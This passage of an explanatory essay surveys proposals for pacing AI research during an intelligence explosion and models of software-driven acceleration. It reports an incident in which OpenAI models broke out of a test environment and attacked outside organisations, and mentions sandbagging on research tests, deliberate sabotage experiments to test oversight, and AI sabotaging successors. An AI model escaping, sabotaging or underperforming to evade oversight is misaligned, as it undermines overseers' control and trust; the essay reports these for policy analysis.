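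In the team's example, moving at full speed carries a 75% risk of takeover. This regime reduces it to around 40% by allowing each of three companies an average takeover risk of about 1% a month. These figures are consistent if the period lasts about 18 months, the team's illustrative estimate of the full-speed time between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the slowdown stretched this period to three years, the monthly allowance would have to fall to about 0.5% to keep the total risk the same.

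Even 1% a month is enormous by ordinary safety standards. The team compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A regulator would also need assessors who can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and no established method exists for this. An earlier METR risk report that the team cites as a precedent gives no probabilities. Companies would push for low estimates, while a hostile government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute are a cruder rule, but violations are easier to prove.

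### Plan A

The American lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone, so the team hopes that domestic pacing will grow into an agreement with China. It had already described such an agreement in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

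The two governments would locate large concentrations of chips, take joint control of existing and new supply, and have all data centres audited, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures and training methods, while those that serve customers would remain private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

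Like MIRI's proposal, Plan A calls for a register of chips, but it would use the register differently. Companies could keep studying new algorithms as long as they published them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how a consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Training compute would continue to grow, and the consortium would try to make it the main source of progress, rather than better algorithms. Governments can measure compute, so they would have more control over the speed of progress.

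The plan also puts much of the delay late in AI development. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development while the industry puts safeguards in place. In an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that development would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI dominates top experts, and that a cap-and-trade scheme for compute would hold growth to one doubling a year. This would give people several years to work with highly capable systems before anyone built a superintelligence.

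One commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubts that this is possible, arguing that millions of expert-level AI systems would escape human control whatever the rules were. Someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replies that regulators would monitor what those systems did, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. This person estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would reach the expert-dominating level undetected before 2040, but a chance of roughly 50% that the deal itself would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

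Kokotajlo and his coauthors acknowledge that a breakdown of Plan A could be dangerous, because all the added chips would become available for a race. They therefore propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would control switches that could destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began. They rejected a complete shutdown because they expect it to be less stable than a deal under which AI still advances and the public shares in the gains. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does.

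Another objection is that the plan doesn't establish who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds plenty of detail in the plan on making compute visible to governments, but no decision procedures. *Total research transparency would be nice* sees publication of the research as the main way participants would arrive at rules. Openness would give American and Chinese officials the same evidence about an algorithm, but they could still disagree about whether it was too dangerous to use, and someone would have to settle the disagreement.

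### Caps and taxes on research compute

Calero would set a hard annual cap on each company's total research compute, regardless of the customers it serves. Below the cap, the company would pay a tax that rose with its use, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. Calero would also cap the compute for any single training run, so that a company could not put its whole allowance into one giant model. Unlike a limit set as a percentage of a company's compute, an annual cap does not rise automatically when the company buys more chips.

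He chooses between caps and taxes by asking how harm increases. If harm might jump once AI reaches some level, as with loss of control, a cap gives certainty about the quantity. If harm grows gradually, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and raises money to deal with the effects. The tax would slow research less as AI became more profitable, because companies would be willing to pay more. That relieves some of the pressure to break the rules, but the tax rate would have to rise to keep the same effect.

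Regulators would count the FLOP in all of a company's research, including failed runs. Companies already track their compute closely, so regulators could begin with internal records and compare them with total capacity minus the compute used to serve customers. A dishonest company could label research as inference. Calero relies on the cap on training runs as a partial check, since a large run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. A company might also split itself into several legal entities to get several allowances. A cap that only the leading companies reach would let their competitors catch up, which could leave more companies close to the danger.

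His tax on deployment addresses a different problem, mass unemployment. The rate would rise with the capability of the AI system in use, on the assumption that stronger systems are more likely to replace workers than to assist them. If replacement turned out to depend on how much AI people used, a flat tax would be better, and if AI didn't replace workers, no tax would be needed. Companies could avoid a high rate by running models that anyone can download. The tax might slow AI research slightly by reducing revenue, but most of the slowdown would have to come from the limits on research compute. Calero is uncertain whether a slowdown will ever be desirable.

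### What researchers and company employees have asked for

The people closest to the technology have so far asked mainly for the ability to slow it down. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. The government could support that effort without delaying any models.

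In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that he called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories and for coordinated safety standards among developers and governments. Bodkin and colleagues add that he proposed capability checkpoints, and quote his view that AI's growing role in building its successors is "starting to happen across the industry". Under these proposals, companies would keep working towards more capable systems, with outside monitoring and some agreement about the pace, whereas MIRI would stop that work altogether.

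Rules that let development continue under supervision would let Amodei's company, Anthropic, stay at the front of the field, which a halt would not. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it means that support for pacing from inside the companies is weaker evidence for stricter limits than it may seem.

Chan and 21 colleagues, a group that includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academic critics of the race, give more detailed advice. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Companies would also disclose how they supervise their AI researchers and any incidents in which those systems misbehaved. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally. Existing reporting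 laws either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report, so a company could automate much of its research without the government knowing.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads. A data centre operator could then stop one company's automated experiments while hospitals and banks kept using the same chips. It would still be difficult to identify which jobs were AI research, as it would be for inspectors under MIRI's agreement. They also want some automated research systems isolated from outside networks, so that models cannot escape or leak. They propose no figures for these limits. They warn that a government could misuse a badly designed power by slowing every company except a favoured one.

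All this would take time to prepare, and progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary lawmaking. The AI Futures Project suggests testing a safety share of 5 to 20% now and agreeing on the auditors in advance. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government's AI testing centre to work with industry on technology for verifying what AI developers do. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparation while leaving open whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. But Calero acknowledges that once preparation gives a government the power to slow AI, it may use that power when another measure would be better.

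### Recognising the moment

A late slowdown needs a trigger, an event or measurement that prompts a government to act. The proposals differ on what would start the slowdown and what would allow companies to speed up again.

| Proposal | What would start it | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of compute | Arrival of the Automated Coder, after trials | Capability measurements, or a Chinese advance that threatened the American lead |
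| Nine-month lag for research models | The same milestone | Newer models become eligible as they age |
| Limit on takeover risk | The same milestone, once assessors are ready | Stronger evidence of safety, or faster Chinese progress |
| Plan A | A political decision after a series of alarming models | Approval of companies' safety cases |
| Caps and taxes on research compute | Several indicators of acceleration, or an automatic circuit-breaker | A scheduled rise in the cap, with more for companies that show they can manage the risk |
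| Tax on deployment | Evidence that AI is replacing workers | Evidence that it is not |

The AI Futures Project describes the Automated Coder milestone both as the full automation of software engineering and as the point at which a company would give up its human engineers before it gave up AI. These points may not coincide, because a company could prefer AI to its engineers while people still did a few essential tasks. An outside auditor using the second description would have to predict how the company would make a choice it will never face.

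Many AI researchers doubt that a better line exists. Field, Douglas and Krueger questioned 25 of them for a study published in 2026, and 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk of AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that participants were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. The sample is small, but two possible rules illustrate the difficulty. A rule against letting AI write more than 80% of a company's code would be easy to state, but Anthropic passed that level by May 2026 while people still directed its research. A rule against AI research that "runs away" would address the danger more directly, but no auditor could apply it.

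*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and four co-authors, proposes a set of indicators rather than a single threshold. By Bodkin and colleagues' account, they include AI performance on research tests, gains in compute efficiency, and the views of research staff. The paper also suggests directing an AI system to sabotage experiments, to test whether a company's oversight would catch it, and measuring how many defects get through review and how long staff take to find them. Together, these indicators would show whether automation is advancing faster than people's ability to supervise it. But they mostly measure what has already happened, and the paper does not set the level at which a government should intervene.

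Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its own published measures would make it slow down. Even a threshold agreed in advance may not settle when to slow down. METR and Anthropic already disagree about Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research. If a slowdown depended on that threshold, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to dispute a finding that its models had crossed it.

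Reporting delays would matter more as research accelerated. In an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, training efficiency first doubles 4.5 months after full automation, and each later doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. A report three months late would miss less than one doubling at the start. By the time progress was approaching ten times its original speed, it would miss nearly four doublings, an almost sixteenfold improvement. The calculation ignores shortages of compute and data, so progress may be slower, but a reporting schedule that works well today could be too slow for the stage it was designed for.

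Companies could also conceal their progress. The AI Futures Project expects that some might train their models to do badly on tests of research ability to avoid stricter limits. Auditors could respond by training the model further on research tasks to bring out what it can do, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both would require auditors to be in place before the tests mattered.

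Some rules depend less on correctly detecting an intelligence explosion. A permanent nine-month lag would automatically have little effect when progress was slow and a strong effect when it was fast. Calero's cap, set some way above current use and rising on a schedule, would similarly constrain companies that tried to expand their research too quickly. A government could introduce such a rule early, when it would impose little burden, and tighten it later. That would reduce the danger of acting too late, but officials would still have to choose how long the lag should be or how fast the cap should rise without knowing their margin for error.

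Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on people instead of models. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff could not, work on that piece would stop until they could, and after repeated failures the unit's authority to release its work would be suspended. A company could start these audits now, without anyone having to agree on what counts as an intelligence explosion. The audits would slow automated research that people did not understand, but they would not stop research that people understood and that was still moving too fast for the rest of society.

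## The case that better software could drive the explosion on existing chips

Several of these proposals, including MIRI's agreement and Plan A, rely on controlling the supply of chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic already run more than a million H100-equivalents each. If automated researchers kept improving the software on those chips, a company might make years of progress without any new ones. A limit on new chips would then come too late, and a training-compute threshold would not catch the more capable models, because each could surpass the last without using more FLOP.

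Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for such a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume the number of chips stays fixed once AI can do all AI research, and ask whether progress would then speed up or die away.

### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough improvements to halve the computing power the system needs. After two months, the same chips can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. By then the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more papers.

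If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and four copies then need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, two copies write the next three in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of copies grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

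The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose r is 1.5. One doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last. But each doubling also lets the company run twice as many AI workers on the same chips, so the next doubling takes only 1.59/2, or about 79%, as long as the last.

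Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is below 1, they get longer.

Efficiency in this calculation covers a model's capability as well as the compute needed to run it. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as a doubling of efficiency if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

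Chan and colleagues derive the same condition from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. In this equation, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and doubling software efficiency divides it by 2^β because the remaining improvements become harder to find. After full automation, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, since r equals λ/β.

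The calculations below apply the doubling-time formula to one value of r on each side of the threshold. In both, the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that a vast automated workforce would cut this to a month or two.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
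| Second | 41 days | 24 days |
| Third | 55 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 12 days |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 300 days | About 100 days |
| Ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) | About four and a half years | Just over four months |

The slower run still matters for policy. Eth and Davidson very roughly equate its 32-fold gain in the first year with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. So even if r were below 1 and governments stopped all growth in compute at the moment of full automation, AI could advance for another year at something like today's rate. The starting point would be much more dangerous than today's, since the systems could already do all AI research.

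In the faster run, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 147 days. That cannot happen, because no software can get unlimited work out of a fixed set of chips. As software approached its limits, r would have to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above the level of the best human researchers.

### What the history of software suggests about r

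Nobody has observed AI systems doing all AI research, so the estimates of r come from data on human researchers. Analysts compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubled once, r was 1.4.

That is Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson treat as the best evidence available. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in other areas, which are less relevant to language models, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

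Eth and Davidson adjust the evidence upwards, to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because it leaves out much of what makes AI useful, such as new capabilities and improvements after the main training run. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, which would not be true in an explosion on fixed hardware. The final range includes values above and below the threshold.

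Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large here too. The 90% interval extends below 1 for two subfields, reaching 0.38 in one, and lies entirely above 1 only for the third.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to illustrate how each doubling of efficiency could take less time than the last. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling raises the pace of progress by about 31%. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck emerges.

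The 17-month figure also depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6. Economists usually expect less than a doubling, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ were 0.6, a value Davidson uses elsewhere, and r were unchanged, the same calculation would give about three years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ has a large effect on how fast. However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and both figures would be shorter if they included an initial jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

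The true r might differ from the estimates for several reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This misses work in neighbouring fields, which distorts r if those fields grew at a different rate. The estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends directly on inference efficiency. And because compute grew rapidly throughout the period, some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

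Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore post-training and the tools that companies build around a model. They may also undervalue gains in capability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do the work of one genius.

### The Davidson and Houlden simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate how much progress an explosion would produce before it ended, which a value of r above 1 does not determine. They simulate software progress on a fixed amount of compute, starting when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times the research labour. They note that these systems would be less capable than a superhuman AI researcher, so in their model the explosion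 can begin before AI surpasses the best human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each of the four inputs, then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates when the automated workforce starts. Five surveyed researchers gave answers that imply a factor of about 10. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

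For r, they began with the figure for image recognition and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
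| Improvements become harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The reduction from 3 to 1.7, for example, uses an OpenAI measurement of progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance. Other steps are judgements, and they are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. Without the adjustment for post-training, the estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and the probability distribution they chose over that range gives an almost 60% chance that r starts above 1. That probability is therefore an input to the simulation rather than a result of it.

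The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. Software could then become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They also guess how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner, since people spend little of their lives studying AI, learn from imperfect materials, and have biological constraints on their brains. Together, these estimates leave room for 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency. Because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress. In the model, r falls steadily to zero over that distance.

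The last input, p, is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles but the compute for experiments stays the same. The median is 0.3. Because extra researchers add so little, the pace changes much more gradually than in the simple runs above, and an accelerating loop takes longer to diverge from a slowing one. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 93% as long as the last instead of 79%, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about seven and a half months. With r at 0.7, it would take about 15 months instead of four and a half years.

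Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. At the recent rate of progress from software and compute together, three years means a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT.

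The probabilities assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses to check the results or assess the risks. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust only its broad finding. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and might be 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. This is useful for policy because even a threefold acceleration would leave a government with a third of the time it expected.

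Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, based his estimate on language models instead of image recognition. Around the beginning of 2025, he put the probability that a software-only explosion could produce about five years' worth of extra algorithmic progress at roughly 50%. He estimated that algorithms were improving three- to fourfold a year while compute grew fourfold and research labour, adjusted for duplicated work, grew 1.6-fold.

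A reader then found an error in his calculation. The corrected equivalent of r was 0.9 if algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year and 0.99 if they improved fourfold, both so close below the threshold that a small change in the assumptions could move the result above it. Greenblatt accepted the correction. He also accepted Davidson's argument that he had given too little weight to gains in capability, and raised his estimate to perhaps 60%.

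### How short a research cycle can become

The formula for r treats every improvement as if it sped up research immediately, but a company first has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

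If every cycle takes at least a week, a year contains at most 52 cycles, each with a finite gain, so progress cannot become infinite however large the gains are. Infinite progress would require the cycles to shrink towards zero fast enough for an infinite number to fit into a limited time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems designed faster computers and ran on them, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, with an infinite number of doublings completed in four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could approach zero.

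This removes the infinity from the theory but does not prevent an explosion. Suppose each cycle takes three months and adds a gain equal to the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability would reach 2, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 by the end of the year, an increase that would still worry a government even though it is finite. Ord regards this type of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, as the normal result of a feedback loop with steadily increasing returns.

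Training a frontier model from scratch can take three months or more, but a company can adjust an existing model, or improve the software around it, much faster. Eth and Davidson add that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain might allow a run that takes a third of the time and still has 10 times the effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden included retraining in their simulation, the results barely changed. But in their model, training runs keep getting shorter as progress accelerates, whereas Ord expects them to reach a minimum length.

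Ord is more sceptical of an explosion than follows from his equations. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, reports that Ord thinks AI improving itself probably won't cause one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delay with a different model. It compares how strongly a gain in AI capability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each extra gain leads to a larger one in a later cycle. But extra gains can grow only by that ratio in each cycle, however fast the research is. At a ratio of 1.5, they could grow about fivefold in a year of three-month cycles, but only 1.7-fold if each cycle took nine months.

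A rule that lengthened the cycle could therefore slow an explosion without removing any chips. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag for research models would do this, and companies couldn't escape it by training more efficiently, since a model that took a week to train would still be subject to the nine-month lag.

### Which limits would still work

If the case for a software explosion is right, a freeze on new chips would slow progress much less after automation than before it. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing compute have each supplied half of recent progress. At that split, a freeze would remove about half of progress. But once software progress is eight times as fast, which is their median estimate, total progress would be 4.5 times the recent pace with new chips and 4 times without them, so a freeze would remove only a ninth. This calculation leaves out the extra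 experiments that new chips would allow, so the real effect of a freeze would be larger, perhaps much larger if research depends heavily on experiments.

MIRI recognises that better methods would weaken any fixed training-compute threshold. But a software explosion could do so in months instead of years. Eth and Davidson consider hardware rules a useful foundation, but think governments would also have to monitor companies' research and test the models those companies use internally.

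Limits on how companies use their existing chips would still slow the loop, because AI researchers run on those chips and use them to test ideas. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's equations, a tenfold cut in all research compute would slow software progress to about a quarter of its pace. A 1,000-fold gain would then take about two and a half years instead of seven and a half months. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares would cut compute for capabilities research by roughly this much.

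The cut would delay progress but would not change r. If progress was accelerating before, it would keep accelerating, but from a slower pace. In Burtsev's simplest model, too, more compute speeds up AI progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. His threshold for self-amplification doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability, and a company could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. A government that waited for visible acceleration before limiting research compute might therefore act only after the loop had become self-amplifying.

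Burtsev also considers several companies that learn from one another. Their shared improvements can make the industry's progress self-amplifying even if no single company's research would be. This is a problem for Plan A, because publishing new algorithms could strengthen the feedback loop that governments were trying to slow, unless governments tightly controlled which algorithms companies could use.

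Eth and Davidson suggest limiting the speed of software progress directly. Companies would commit not to build systems that would speed up software progress beyond some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, until they had protected their models from theft, could prevent an AI system from sabotaging its successors, and had outside approval for major decisions. They would also have to measure software progress continuously and report it to a trusted third party. Unlike a freeze on chips, this limit would apply whatever caused the acceleration, but software progress is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

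## The case against slowing AI research by policy

A limit on AI research could work as intended and still do more harm than good. It might delay cures, give a government too much power, or let China take the lead. It might also be unnecessary, if AI research will slow anyway.

### What the pacing letter takes for granted

In August 2026, Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, published a reply to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. They also led the longer report behind the reply, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* By then, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the letter, which calls for tools to pace automated AI research. The letter contains no argument for these tools, so Fist and Khan reconstruct the claims it depends on: that companies are close to fully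 automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace the research is a good response.

The claim about automation has some support. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. But it was unclear whether automation was speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests showed its latest models improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, which makes the claim more plausible, at least for Anthropic.

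Fist and Khan argue that faster research could lead to dangerous capabilities sooner and leave people less able to supervise it. Their main example of lost control is an incident in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. They consider the risks hard to evaluate on current evidence, but plausible enough to take seriously.

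Some critics of slowing AI research by policy object most to the word "pacing", which could mean almost any policy. They expect that if automated research caused a serious incident, public pressure would produce hasty laws, and they point to a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research, but it would also deny new computing power to every other use of AI.

Fist and Khan would instead specify in advance which research activities pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving customers, developing applications or making AI safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. They would start preparing now, so their reply is closer to conditional support for pacing than to rejection.

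The Institute for Progress report sets five tests for any measure adopted in the near term. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be low. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. MIRI's halt would fail the third test, because the losses would be enormous if the danger were small. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares of compute would slow the spread of existing AI less, since most compute would go to customers, but they would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not follow.

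The institute's programme is not entirely consistent. It wants to shift effort away from ever more capable models and also to extend the American lead over China, goals that a commenter on the post saw as conflicting. The institute would extend the lead partly by tightening controls on chip exports, which need not speed up American research. But it also wants more electricity and data centres in the United States, and without limits on their use, these would give companies more compute for automating research.

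### What delay would cost

Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could postpone new cures and abundant robotic labour. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring such benefits years or decades sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mainly at Google DeepMind, reports the argument that delaying progress in medicine, climate science and productivity could itself destabilise societies. None of the three sources estimates how much harm a delay would cause.

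About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the population. This is an upper limit on the medical harm from delay. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A six-month delay would need a reduction of about 0.4 points, and a twenty-year halt about 15.

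By this measure, someone who put the total risk of extinction at 0.1% would reject even a six-month delay. Someone who put it at 10% could accept a delay of several years if it removed much of the risk, but would reject a twenty-year halt even if it eliminated the risk. This counts against MIRI's argument that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt that might last for decades. But the twenty-year halt would be acceptable if AI prevented fewer than two-thirds of deaths, or if the calculation included future generations.

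The medical harm from a short delay is probably far below the limit. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and even MIRI's agreement would allow AI research on drug discovery. New treatments must also be tested in clinical trials and manufactured. If AI were producing more promising drugs than hospitals could test, a few months without better models would make little difference. This is less true of a delay lasting decades, because hospitals and regulators could have expanded in that time to keep up.

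Economic losses also grow with the length of the delay. Suppose advanced AI would raise annual growth from 3% to 10%. A one-year delay would then leave output about 6% lower in every later year than without the delay, and a twenty-year delay would leave it 73% lower. A slowdown that moved compute from research to serving customers would recover some of this loss by spreading the benefits of existing models sooner.

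### Who would control the power to stop research

A government that can decide which experiments may run can also decide which companies succeed. Chan and colleagues concede this danger, even though they want governments to prepare such powers. A government could also exempt its own projects. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over the work of the state, a leader will need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. A government that had stopped private research while continuing its own would have fewer rivals to resist it.

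Policies that give officials more discretion are easier to abuse, and the AI Futures Project's limit on takeover risk would give them more than its fixed shares of compute. The Institute for Progress wants to avoid a regulator that is easy to misuse, yet it would give considerable influence to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The centre would place staff inside AI companies, award them contracts for safety and security work, and advise on export controls. Each of these roles would be useful, but together they would give officials several ways to favour a particular company.

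Leaving AI research unslowed could also concentrate power. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and Fist and Khan fear that faster research would widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can use. As an example of corporate power, they cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, which an intelligence explosion could change.

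The danger of abuse is a reason to restrict how governments use these powers, but it doesn't show that society would be safer without them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish key information about their own AI systems, require those systems to follow the law, and give citizens access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuses. But such safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that acquired the power to halt research in an emergency might have it long before they were ready.

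### Whether a slower America would lose its lead

President Trump rejects a slowdown mainly because of competition with China, as Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Genewein and colleagues describe a more general version of this argument. States that adopt technologies to increase their wealth and military power tend to survive and expand, while those that hold back lose influence. A government that prefers slower progress may therefore feel unable to choose it. AI companies could also move their work to countries with weaker rules.

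The AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with weaker American models to learn from, and less worth stealing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

If American companies kept developing models at the same speed but waited an extra six months to release them, Chinese companies would learn from each model six months later. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap between them to stay about the same or even widen. But delaying releases would not slow research inside the American companies, where an intelligence explosion would happen.

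ChinaTalk expects limits on compute, or on using AI for research, to shrink the United States' lead over China substantially, but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than it might seem. If a company's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, giving up half would leave it with as much as it had six months earlier. But a tenfold cut in research compute, roughly what the AI Futures Project's fixed shares would impose, would set it back about 20 months. The company would keep the models it had already built, and China is short of chips, but ChinaTalk's argument that the United States would keep some of its lead is still weaker for severe limits than for moderate ones.

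This reply to the rivalry argument also depends on American models being easy to copy. The Institute for Progress wants to protect them from theft and stop Chinese companies from training on their outputs. If that worked, China might fall 13 to 14 months behind, which would give the United States more time for a slowdown. But each month of slowdown would then shorten the lead by about a month, because Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress. The United States could speed up again before China overtook it, if it could tell how close China was.

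### Whether AI research will slow down without a policy

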